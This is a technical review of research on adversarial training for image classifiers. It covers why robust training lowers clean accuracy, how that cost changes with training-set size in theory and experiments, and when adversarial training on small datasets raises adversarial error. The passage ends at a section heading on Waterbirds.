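Adversarially trained models usually misclassify more unaltered images than standard ones. The clean-accuracy cost is the clean accuracy of standard training minus that of adversarial training, at the same training-set size. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared published robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The average cost was 7.6 points for 96 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and 3.5 points for 20 models at an L2 budget of 0.5. On CIFAR-100 it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 for the ten models with an exact architecture match. (These are rough averages, because some of the robust models had extra training data and the ordinary models come from other people's training runs.)

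CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so a shortage of examples might explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more on CIFAR-100. The finer distinctions between its 100 classes might also explain it.

Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that clean accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that they need not conflict, and that adversarial training may just need more examples to reach the same clean accuracy. If a shortage of examples is the only cause, the drop in clean accuracy should shrink towards zero as the training set grows, and a reduced dataset may greatly exaggerate it. If the two goals do conflict, some of the drop will remain however large the training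 set is.

### Weak features and a permanent cost

Tsipras and colleagues support their argument with an artificial problem that has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases},\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

With $p=0.95$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, the strong feature alone gives 95% clean accuracy. Each weak feature is almost useless by itself, since for $d=3{,}072$ its mean is only 0.054 and its noise has standard deviation 1. But the average of all the weak features has a mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign gives 99.9% clean accuracy.

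An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$, here 0.108, can shift the average of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. This reduces the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the weak features to 0.1%. The attacker cannot flip the strong feature, because turning $+1$ into $-1$ would take a far larger budget.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its clean error is $\delta$, its adversarial accuracy against this attacker is at most

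$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is $19\delta$ for $p=0.95$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% adversarial accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof uses the fact that an attacked input of class $+1$ whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like a clean input of class $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that outputs $+1$ is right about the attacked input and wrong about the clean one. Such attacked inputs make up 95% of their class, and the clean inputs they resemble make up 5% of theirs, so adversarial accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error.

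This bound does not depend on training-set size. The best robust classifier uses only the strong feature and reaches 95% clean and adversarial accuracy, while the best standard classifier is almost perfect on clean inputs. The robust classifier's clean accuracy is therefore about five points lower even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training of a common linear classifier gives the weak features zero weight.

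They found something similar in linear classifiers that separate the digits 5 and 7 in MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget, and it raised adversarial accuracy from 15% to 75% at a budget of 0.2.

In the model, no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. Critics doubt that this holds for photographs, because researchers choose perturbation budgets small enough that people hardly notice the change, which makes a person an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than trained models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's best models may owe their accuracy to such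 features and would lose it under adversarial training.

### The staircase

Raghunathan and colleagues built a regression problem, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. The best predictor for this problem is also robust, so any drop in clean performance from adversarial training must come from the limited sample.

Most inputs are whole numbers from 0 to $s-1$. With a small probability $\delta$, the input instead lies a distance $\varepsilon$ to the left or right of a whole number. The correct output is the nearest whole number, plus random noise, so the true function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. Most of the data lies on the five lowest steps. The learner fits a smooth curve, a cubic spline, with a penalty on curvature. Standard training fits the curve to the training points. Adversarial training fits it to the worst of the three positions $i-\varepsilon$,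 $i$ and $i+\varepsilon$ around each training point.

As an example, take ten steps, $\varepsilon=0.25$, $\delta=0.01$ and no noise. In a small sample, suppose that only the inputs 0 to 4 appear:

1. Standard training finds the straight line $f(x)=x$, which passes through every training point and has no curvature.
2. The line is also right about the inputs 5 to 9, which the learner has never seen. It is wrong only between whole numbers, by 0.25. Such inputs come up 1% of the time, so the average squared error is $0.01\times0.25^2\approx0.0006$.
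3. Adversarial training must output 4 at 3.75, at 4 and at 4.25. The curve has to flatten at every step and climb in between.
4. Past the last step in the sample, the curve carries on almost flat. If it stayed at exactly 4, its squared errors on the inputs 5 to 9 would be 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Each of these inputs comes up about 1% of the time, so the average squared error on clean inputs is about 0.52.

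In a sample of 25,000, each of the rare steps appears more than 200 times. Adversarial training now forces the correct output at all three positions around every step, so the curve matches the true staircase wherever data can occur. Standard training fits only two or three points beside each rare step, so its curve can still cut across the corners there. The adversarially trained curve is slightly better on clean inputs.

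In their simulations, which included noise and a curvature penalty tuned separately for each method and sample size, adversarial training had higher clean error than standard training on small samples. The gap closed as the sample grew, and adversarial training eventually had the lower error. The tuning probably made the gap on small samples smaller than in the arithmetic above. The fitting problem is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a bad solution, and the higher error on small samples must be statistical. Adding randomly perturbed training points, a milder procedure than adversarial training, raised clean error similarly.

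The result reverses if the staircase is flattened so that the correct output is zero everywhere. The robust predictor is then a horizontal line, one of the simplest possible curves. Adversarial training had the lower error at every training-set size, because requiring the same output for three neighbouring inputs makes the curve less sensitive to noise. Without noise, both methods would do equally well, since each would need only one example.

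In these simulations, adversarial training on small training sets lowers clean accuracy when the robust predictor is more complicated than one that only fits the clean data. Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 behaves like the staircase simulation and MNIST like the flat-line one.

### How correct information can raise clean error

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy in the staircase problem even though all the examples it adds are correctly labeled. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how this happens in a linear model with three parameters.

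Suppose the true parameters are $(1,0,c)$, and the learner always picks the parameters of smallest norm that fit its data. One training example with input $(0,0,1)$ determines only $c$, so the learner picks $(0,0,c)$. Now add an example with input $(1,1,0)$ and its correct label, 1. The first two parameters must now sum to 1, and the smallest-norm choice splits that total equally, giving $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,c)$. The new example reduces the error in the first parameter from 1 to $\tfrac12$ but increases the error in the second from 0 to $\tfrac12$.

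Whether this helps depends on the test inputs. If they vary equally in both directions, with variance 1, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the variance along the second direction is 10, the error rises from 1 to $0.25+2.5=2.75$. The extra example is correct, but the error rises because the learner poorly estimates the part of the parameters that the examples leave undetermined. Once the examples determine all three parameters, this increase disappears.

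A neural network has far more parameters than training images, so, as in the three-parameter model, many solutions fit the training data. In that model, adversarial training can lead to a solution that does worse on clean data, but this doesn't establish that the same thing happens on CIFAR-10.

### The size experiments

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy. The effect was clear on MNIST and weaker on the other two datasets. As the subsets grew, the advantage disappeared, and the adversarially trained networks became less accurate on clean images than the standard ones. The pattern was similar for L2 and L-infinity perturbation budgets.

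They explain the early advantage as a kind of data augmentation, in which the altered images teach the network to ignore changes that don't matter. Their linear MNIST experiment suggests a related reason. In a small sample, some pixels correlate with the label by chance. Standard training uses these pixels, while adversarial training ignores any pixel whose correlation is weaker than the budget.

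On the full datasets, the cost depended strongly on the budget. Standard training had 99.31% clean accuracy on MNIST and 92.20% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training gave these results:

| Dataset | L-infinity budget | Clean accuracy | Clean-accuracy cost | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.36% | −0.05 points | 95.05% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 98.99% | 0.32 points | 92.86% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.37% | 1.94 points | 89.92% |
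| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 89.64% | 2.56 points | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 86.54% | 5.66 points | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 79.57% | 12.63 points | 41.93% |

At the smallest MNIST budget, adversarial training raised clean accuracy by only five test images, which is noise. The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the training recipe. When half of each CIFAR-10 training batch consisted of unaltered images, the drop at 8/255 shrank from 12.6 to 7.5 points, but adversarial accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

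Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10. They trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet on 1,250 to 50,000 images, with maximum perturbations from 1/255 to 4/255, and adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. The networks fitted their training images at every set size, so the reduction comes from a difference in how well standard and adversarially trained networks generalise.

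They introduce the problem with another pair of networks, trained on all of CIFAR-10. The network with standard training has 95.2% clean and 3.5% adversarial accuracy, and the one with adversarial training has 87.3% and 45.8%, so adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points. The adversarial training figures match those of Mądry and colleagues' network at 8/255, which is at least twice the perturbation limit used for any of the curves, so the curves don't end at 7.9 points.

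The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different ranges of sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues remark that when CIFAR-10 is reduced by a factor of 500, to 100 images, the adversarially trained network can be slightly more accurate on clean test images. Together with the early advantage in the other study, this suggests that the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training is around zero or negative at 100 images, peaks at some larger size, and is shrinking by the time the training set passes a few thousand.

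No single experiment covers both the rise and the fall in the clean-accuracy gap between standard and adversarial training, and the studies use different networks and budgets. With almost no training data, both methods score near the 10% expected from guessing, so the gap starts near zero. If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy at any larger training-set size, the gap must first have grown. This reasoning doesn't explain the later fall, so the fall is more informative than the rise.

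### The disagreement over MNIST

On MNIST, the studies disagree. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on the full dataset lowered clean accuracy by 1.94 points at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same budget and found that adversarial training had lower clean error than standard training from 120 images upwards. The gap was largest on small training sets and shrank as they grew, until both methods reached about the same small error.

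Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to the starting weights. They used Xavier initialization, which scales each layer's random starting weights to its number of connections so that signals stay a similar size as they pass through the network. Adversarial training then converged faster and did not reduce clean accuracy. They say that with the other initialization, it had not converged even after many epochs. Standard training worked equally well with both.

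The accuracies support them. Their network had 91% adversarial accuracy on the full dataset, against 89.9% for Tsipras and colleagues, so it did not gain clean accuracy by giving up robustness. The network of Mądry and colleagues, whose architecture Tsipras and colleagues adopted, had 98.8% clean accuracy at the same budget, a cost of only 0.4 points. A cost that moves from 1.9 to 0.4 to nothing when people train similar networks differently says little about the digits themselves. (The comparison isn't perfect, because Raghunathan and colleagues used a small three-layer network and averaged only two trials per size.)

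Standard training was insensitive to the initialization, but adversarial training was extremely sensitive to it. On a reduced dataset, the effect of a poor initialization can therefore be mistaken for a loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. Retuning both methods at every dataset size would help, but a researcher who tunes only the learning rate and weight decay might still miss the initialization problem.

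### When more data widens the cost

Neither explanation settles how the clean-accuracy gap between standard and adversarially trained models changes as the training set grows. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) derived this change for a simple linear classifier. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied when more data makes the adversarially trained model itself worse on clean inputs. This is a separate question, because the gap can widen while both models improve, as long as the standard one improves faster.

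Their main setting is a version of Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model in which each feature $j$ has its own mean ($\mu_j$ in class $+1$ and $-\mu_j$ in class $-1$) and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The classifier gives each feature a weight $w_j$ between $-1$ and $1$, and its loss on an example is $-y\langle w,x\rangle$. This loss is linear, so it decreases without limit as the score for the correct class grows.

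Let $u_j$ be the average of $y\,x_j$ over the training examples, which estimates $\mu_j$. Standard training maximises $u_jw_j$, so it gives every feature full weight with the sign of $u_j$. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ subtracts $\varepsilon|w_j|$, so adversarial training maximises

$$u_jw_j-\varepsilon|w_j|.$$

Adversarial training gives feature $j$ full weight if its apparent size, $|u_j|$, exceeds the budget $\varepsilon$, and zero weight otherwise.

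If the true $\mu_j$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the attacker is weak. With few examples, $u_j$ is noisy and often falls below $\varepsilon$, so adversarial training drops a feature that it should keep. At first this puts its clean accuracy only slightly below that of standard training, because standard training often gets the sign of such a feature wrong. As the sample grows, standard training becomes reliable sooner than adversarial training, and the gap in clean accuracy widens. Eventually $u_j$ settles above $\varepsilon$, both methods keep the feature, and the gap goes to zero.

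If $\mu_j$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the attacker is strong. With few examples, $u_j$ sometimes exceeds $\varepsilon$ by chance, and adversarial training keeps a feature that is useful on clean inputs. More data make this less likely, and training eventually drops the feature for good because it is too small to survive an attack. The loss of clean accuracy therefore rises with every added example towards a positive limit. This is how the permanent loss described by Tsipras and colleagues depends on sample size.

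The table shows how much adversarial training raises linear loss on clean data, compared with standard training, for one feature with $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=2$. A value of 1 means that standard training fully uses the feature and adversarial training does not use it at all.

| Training examples | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=0.9$ | $\varepsilon=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
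| 10 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

For a weak attacker, Chen and colleagues proved that the cost keeps rising at least until

$$n=\max\left\{\frac32,\ 2\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\right\}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

This is 6 examples for $\varepsilon=0.5$ in the table and 18 for $\varepsilon=0.9$, and it grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\mu$. It also grows as the feature gets weaker relative to the noise. If the noise is 20 times the signal and $\varepsilon$ is half the signal, the drop in clean accuracy keeps growing until at least 600 examples. Someone who stopped at 500 would see only the increase and might conclude that more data makes the drop worse.

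### The three regimes

Min and colleagues divide attackers into three regimes according to what happens to the clean error of the adversarially trained model:

- Against a weak attacker, whose budget is well below the signal $\mu$, every added example lowers the clean error.
- Against a medium attacker, whose budget is just below the signal, the clean error falls, then rises for a while, and finally falls again. The rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as the budget approaches the signal.
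- Against a strong attacker, whose budget exceeds the signal, the clean error rises with every added example after a possible short fall at the start.

Their intuition is that more data improve the learner's estimate of the population but also give the attacker more examples to corrupt, and that in the medium regime these effects are close enough in size for the harmful one to temporarily outweigh the other.

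The theorem for the medium regime has a problem. Both papers use the formula $\mathrm{sign}(u-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u))$ for the adversarially trained weight, which gives $-1$ when $u$ lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$. That weight scores $-(u+\varepsilon)$ in the expression above, while a weight of zero scores 0, so the formula doesn't give the maximum. With the correct weight, the cost in the theorem of Chen and colleagues is half as large but has the same shape. For Min and colleagues the correction matters more. The expected clean loss of the adversarially trained model on one feature becomes

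$$-\mu\left[\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,(\mu-\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,(\mu+\varepsilon)}{\sigma}\right)-1\right],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. When $\varepsilon<\mu$, both terms with $\Phi$ grow with $n$, so the loss falls with every example and the medium regime disappears.

The strong regime still occurs. With $\mu=1$, $\sigma=2$ and $\varepsilon=1.5$, the average score for the correct class (the negative of the loss) rises from 0.30 with one training example to 0.32 with two, then falls to 0.21 with ten and 0.006 with a hundred.

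Min and colleagues also report results that don't depend on the formula. They simulated a one-dimensional problem with $\mu=\sigma=1$ and counted classification errors instead of using the linear loss. For budgets between 0.7 and 1.0, the clean error rose and then fell as the training set grew, so something like the medium regime occurs there too. In a support vector machine with two features of signal 1, more data raised the clean loss at a budget of 0.7, well below the signal.

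They also proved a result about classification errors in what they call the Manhattan model. It has $N$ columns, each with one point of class $+1$ at height $\mu$ and one of class $-1$ at height $-\mu$. The classifier draws a boundary whose height can differ from column to column and stays at zero wherever the training data don't require it to move. With no data, the boundary is at zero everywhere and classifies every point correctly.

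Suppose the training set contains the upper point of some column. To protect it against a budget $\varepsilon$, adversarial training lowers the boundary there to $\mu-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is greater than $2\mu$, the boundary now lies below the other point of the column, which becomes an error. Every column that enters the training set costs one error, so the expected clean error is

$$\frac12\left[1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)^n\right].$$

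With ten columns, the error rises from 5% after one training example to 33% after ten and almost 50% after fifty. If $\varepsilon$ is less than $2\mu$, the error is zero at every training-set size.

### What linear loss and Gaussian data leave out

Linear loss is a poor proxy for accuracy. With 100 features, $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=2$, if adversarial training drops half of the features, the average score for the correct class falls from 100 to 50, which raises the linear loss substantially. But the noise in the score also falls, and clean accuracy only drops from almost exactly 100% to 99.98%. A widening gap in linear loss may therefore not show up in the accuracy that image studies report.

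Chen and colleagues' theorem also implies that adversarial training never does better than standard training on clean data, which contradicts the MNIST experiments. Their regression example shows how much this result depends on the loss function. With Gaussian inputs, squared error and a single training example, standard training has infinite expected error because it divides by an input that may be very close to zero, while adversarial training has finite expected error.

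The effect of more data also depends on the input distribution. In the same regression problem with Gaussian inputs, Chen and colleagues found that the gap in clean performance between adversarial and standard training widened with more data at every perturbation budget they tried, even 0.05. When the inputs were whole numbers with an average of 6, the gap shrank for budgets up to 6 and widened above that. They suggest that this is because Gaussian inputs crowd together as the sample grows, whereas different whole numbers are always at least 1 apart.

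Images are closer to the spaced-out case. The smallest L-infinity distance Yang and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes is 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget of 8/255. In the Manhattan model, more data hurt only when the budget exceeds the whole distance between the classes. In the version of their paper published in 2021, Min and colleagues say that they include the strong regime mainly for completeness and that budgets in practice don't usually exceed the signal.

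They add that realistic experiments show similar behaviour, and cite the size curves of Tsipras and colleagues and of Raghunathan and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 curve is weak support for this, because it shows the clean-accuracy gap between standard and adversarial training shrinking as the training set grows. A gap in either direction only compares the two methods, so it is not evidence that the adversarially trained model gets worse as data are added.

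A linear classifier also has fewer ways to resist perturbations than a network. Chen and colleagues proved the same two regimes for near-binary features. An MNIST-like example with a signal of 0.47 per pixel and a perturbation budget of 0.6, both on a scale from −1 to +1, falls into the strong regime, where the linear theory predicts that the loss of clean accuracy only grows as the training set gets larger. Networks trained on MNIST lost little or no clean accuracy, presumably because they can learn to round each pixel before using it.

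The theory probably applies to some features of an image. CIFAR-10 contains faint features that help a standard network but are too small to survive an attack, so a robust model cannot rely on them at any training-set size. Losing them lowers clean accuracy only if nothing else in the image carries the same information. That is the case in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. In a photograph of an animal, the shape may be enough to classify it once the network has trained on enough examples.

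### What a curve of cost against size can decide

A drop in clean accuracy that grows with training-set size doesn't favour either explanation. Chen and colleagues find that the drop grows and later vanishes with a weak attacker, but grows and persists with a strong one. The two cases look the same on a small enough training subset.

A falling curve is more useful because it shows that a shortage of data caused part of the drop in clean accuracy at small training-set sizes, and that adding examples does not always make the drop larger. If the drop keeps shrinking as the training set grows, its size on the full dataset is an upper limit on any permanent drop for that budget and training method. The CIFAR-10 curve therefore supports Raghunathan and colleagues' view that scarce data matter. Their further claim that the drop would disappear with enough data is an extrapolation.

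An invented example shows how risky the extrapolation is. Suppose the cost in percentage points follows one of these two curves:

$$12\left(\frac{n}{1{,}250}\right)^{-0.25}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2+10\left(\frac{n}{1{,}250}\right)^{-0.35}.$$

Two possible curves for the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training both start at 12 points with 1,250 training images and fall to about 4.8 with 50,000, never differing by more than 0.35 points in between. An experiment with 10,000 test images and two training runs per size could not distinguish them. With more data, the first curve approaches zero while the second never falls below 2, but even at five million images they would differ by only about one point (1.5 against 2.5). Experiments can extend the measured curve by adding images to the full training set, though the added images may differ from the originals.

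If the drop in clean accuracy stayed the same as the training set grew, that wouldn't prove an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness either. Prach and Lampert prove in their No Free Robustness theorem that, for any training-set size, there are problems where a perfect robust classifier exists but no method can learn it from that many examples. The drop could therefore stay constant up to the full size of CIFAR-10 and still disappear with an enormous training set.

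The distances between images are more direct evidence on whether a conflict exists. The CIFAR-10 training images are far enough apart to meet the condition of Yang and colleagues' theorem at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The strict version of the conflict, in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust, therefore does not hold for CIFAR-10 at that budget, unless closer pairs are common among images outside the dataset.

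The weaker version is still possible: current networks and training methods may lose accuracy when they give up brittle features. Distance measurements cannot test this. Plotting the gap in clean accuracy against training-set size can, but only for methods that someone has trained, and the MNIST dispute shows that changing the starting weights may be enough to eliminate the gap. A convincing curve would therefore need several budgets, both methods retuned at every size, and enough different subsets to distinguish a gap that is levelling off from one that is still shrinking slowly.

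## When adversarial training on few images lowers adversarial accuracy

Adversarial training usually raises adversarial accuracy but somewhat lowers clean accuracy. Clarysse and colleagues (2022, published at ICLR 2023) found cases where it lowers both. On small training sets, networks trained against a certain kind of attack resisted that attack less well than networks trained only on unaltered images. On larger training sets, adversarial training did better.

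Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more when CIFAR-10 is cut down. The finding of Clarysse and colleagues goes further, because here adversarial training lowers adversarial accuracy, which it is meant to raise. Their comparison also differs from that of Schmidt and colleagues, who compared how many images are needed for clean and for adversarial accuracy. Clarysse and colleagues compare standard and adversarial training by adversarial accuracy alone.

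### Directed attacks

Clarysse and colleagues call an attack directed if it uses its budget to remove information about the class. Examples are a sticker over part of a stop sign's text, or motion blur on a flying bird but not on the sky behind it. The attack must leave the correct label unchanged, so a person can still read the sign and recognise the bird. Rotating the whole photograph is just as visible, but it isn't directed because it doesn't target the object.

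An ordinary L-infinity attack searches for any small change the network is sensitive to, which may be a faint pattern that has little to do with the object. A directed attack harms every sensible classifier in roughly the same way. The 2022 version of the paper defines an attack as directed if, for any model with low clean error, the worst perturbation points in nearly the same direction as the worst perturbation for the ideal classifier. Nobody has the ideal classifier for photographs, so whether an image attack counts as directed is a matter of judgement.

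### Clean error and susceptibility

Clarysse and colleagues work with errors, which are 100% minus the corresponding accuracy. They define susceptibility as the share of test images for which some permitted perturbation changes the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. A model fails on an attacked image if it was already wrong or if the attack can change its answer. Therefore

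$$\text{adversarial error}\ \le\ \text{clean error}+\text{susceptibility}.$$

Adversarial training pushes the model towards predictions that don't change when an attack perturbs the image. A model can achieve this by using the evidence in the image less. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has zero susceptibility but 90% clean error. If clean error rises by more than susceptibility falls, their sum rises, and adversarial error can rise too.

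The bound is loose because it counts an image twice if the model misclassifies it and the attack can also change the prediction. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, use an exact version that adds only the boundary error to the clean error. The boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but misclassifies under attack. The difference between the two versions matters for the CIFAR-10 results.

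### The linear theorem

Clarysse and colleagues prove their theorem for artificial data with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example is a list of $d$ values. The first value is the signal, $y\,r/2$, whose sign always gives the label. The other $d-1$ values are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and contain no information about the label. The attacker may change the signal by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}$, which is less than $r/2$, so the attack can never flip the signal's sign. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first value is therefore always correct, even under attack.

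The learner starts without information about which value is the signal. It picks the linear classifier with the largest margin, the one whose boundary is farthest from its nearest training example. Gradient descent on the usual logistic loss converges to this classifier if it runs long enough. Adversarial training with budget $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ does the same after moving every training example towards the true boundary, which reduces the signal to $r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$.

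If there are fewer than $d-1$ training examples, the learner can separate them by their noise alone, because random points in many dimensions lie far apart. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin that the noise values can provide. The learner then weights the signal and the best noise direction in the ratio

$$\left(\frac r2-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}\right):\gamma.$$

A larger training budget makes the signal look weaker, so the learner relies more on noise. The resulting adversarial error on new examples is

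$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{te}})}{\sigma\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. This rises with every increase in $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ up to $r/2$. Setting $\varepsilon_{\text{te}}=0$ gives the clean error, which rises too.

The margin $\gamma$ varies between training sets. With probability at least $1-\beta$, it lies within $\sigma\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln(2/\beta)/n}\right)$ of $\sigma\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$. A second part of the theorem uses this range to give a lower bound on the harm from adversarial training.

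### A worked example

Take $r=12$, $d=1{,}000$, $\sigma=1$ and a test budget of 4.5. With 50 training examples, the central value of $\gamma$ is $\sqrt{999/50}\approx4.47$.

1. Standard training sees the full signal of 6, so it weights signal and noise in the ratio 6 to 4.47.
2. The attacker reduces the signal of a new example from 6 to 1.5. The signal then adds $6\times1.5=9$ to the score of the correct class, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 4.47. The classifier is wrong if the noise falls more than $9/4.47\approx2.01$ standard deviations below zero, which happens 2.2% of the time.
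3. Adversarial training with a budget of 4.5 sees a signal of only 1.5, so its ratio is 1.5 to 4.47.
4. Under the same attack, the signal now adds $1.5\times1.5=2.25$. The noise only has to fall 0.50 standard deviations below zero, and the error is 30.7%.

| Training examples | Central value of $\gamma$ | Adversarial error, standard training | Adversarial error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
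| 5 | 14.1 | 26% | 44% |
| 50 | 4.47 | 2.2% | 30.7% |
| 500 | 1.41 | near 0% | 5.6% |

Adversarial training does the most harm at the middle training-set size. With five examples, standard training also learns hardly any of the signal, and with 500, the margin available from fitting noise is smaller than the margin from even a weakened signal.

These figures are rough because they use a single value for $\gamma$, which is random. At 50 examples, the theorem's 95% range for $\gamma$ gives an error between 0.2% and 6% for standard training and between 23% and 35% for adversarial training. At 500 examples, the central value overstates the margin. A more exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives $\gamma\approx1.03$, which lowers the 5.6% figure to about 1.5%.

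In this model, standard training has lower adversarial error at every training-set size below $d-1$. The theorem explains why adversarial training can raise adversarial error on small training sets, but not why it becomes better than standard training on larger ones. The evidence that it does comes from experiments on images.

Nor does susceptibility fall in this example. Adversarial training raises the clean error only from 0% to 2.2%, while susceptibility rises from 2.2% to 30.7%. The classifier has become easier to fool because it leans less on the signal. Susceptibility falls only when the classifier uses the signal so little that changing it no longer matters much. That happens with a weaker signal, as in another of the paper's settings, with $r=6$, a test budget of 2.5 and 50 examples:

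| Training budget | Clean error | Susceptibility | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 37% | 37% |
| 2.5 | 37% | 21% | 48% |

Here the classifier changes its prediction less often under attack but is wrong more often. About half of the remaining changes turn a wrong prediction into a correct one, but these don't help because the attacker can leave those examples unperturbed.

### Why the direction of the attack matters

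The attacker in the theorem knows which value holds the signal. Clarysse and colleagues show that the result also holds for small L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. The best L1 attack on a linear classifier changes only the value with the largest weight, which in their setting is the signal.

The same linear model shows why the usual budgets behave differently. An L2 attack with budget $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin of every classifier with unit-length weights by exactly $\varepsilon$. This doesn't change the ranking of classifiers, so adversarial training picks the same one as standard training and has no effect, provided the training examples remain separable. An L-infinity attack lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is about 25 for a direction spread over 999 noise values, but 1 for the signal alone. Adversarial training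 then moves the learner away from the noise and towards the signal, which should help. This last result assumes that the signal sits in a single value, which is not true of photographs, but it shows that adversarial training can push a learner in opposite directions depending on the attack.

### Black masks on small CIFAR-10 subsets

On CIFAR-10, the attacker blacks out one 2×2 square anywhere in the image. The square covers four of the image's 1,024 pixels, and a person can still recognise the object. At test time, Clarysse and colleagues tried every position, so their adversarial accuracy is exact for this attack.

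An exhaustive search is too slow for training, so the program used the gradient to find the $K$ most promising positions for each image, tried those, and trained on the most harmful one. The main experiments used $K=4$ and a ResNet-18 network. Compared with standard training, adversarial training gave higher adversarial error on small subsets but lower on large ones. The paper plots both curves but doesn't state the subset size at which they cross.

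For 500 images, it gives figures for four other networks. The last column here is the boundary error, obtained by subtracting clean error from adversarial error.

| Network | Training | Clean error | Susceptibility | Adversarial error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | standard | 44% | 50% | 64% | 20% |
| ResNet-34 | adversarial | 52% | 40% | 66% | 14% |
| ResNet-50 | standard | 45% | 47% | 62% | 17% |
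| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 53% | 45% | 68% | 15% |
| VGG-11 | standard | 40% | 43% | 55% | 15% |
| VGG-11 | adversarial | 48% | 34% | 63% | 15% |
| VGG-16 | standard | 41% | 48% | 60% | 19% |
| VGG-16 | adversarial | 50% | 42% | 65% | 15% |

Adversarial training raised clean error by eight or nine points in every network. It lowered boundary error by at most six points, and did not lower it in VGG-11, so adversarial error rose by two to eight points.

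Clean error plus susceptibility, the looser bound on adversarial error, would have been misleading here. It fell from 94 to 92 points for ResNet-34 and from 83 to 82 for VGG-11, yet adversarial error rose for both. Much of the fall in susceptibility came from images that the network already misclassified, where a stable prediction does not reduce adversarial error.

All four networks show the increase, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results because only one subset was used per size. An unusual set of 500 images could have affected all four. The two-point difference for ResNet-34 could easily disappear with another subset, though the eight-point difference for VGG-11 is harder to attribute to chance.

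How well these networks fit the theory is also debatable. The definition of a directed attack refers to models with low clean error, but these networks misclassify at least 40% of unaltered images even after standard training.

### A stronger training attack made matters worse

The linear theory predicts that, for directed attacks on small datasets, the attack used in training can be too strong, because a more thorough search hides the class information more effectively. Researchers usually worry that the training attack is too weak, since a network may learn to resist it and then fail against a better one, a problem called catastrophic overfitting.

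Clarysse and colleagues tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images by increasing $K$, the number of mask positions tried for each training image. Susceptibility fell as $K$ grew, but clean error rose faster, so adversarial error increased. This is probably the best evidence that the mechanism in the theorem is relevant to the networks. If adversarial training had failed only because its approximate attack missed the worst masks, a larger $K$ should have lowered adversarial error.

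### Lighting and motion blur on Waterbirds

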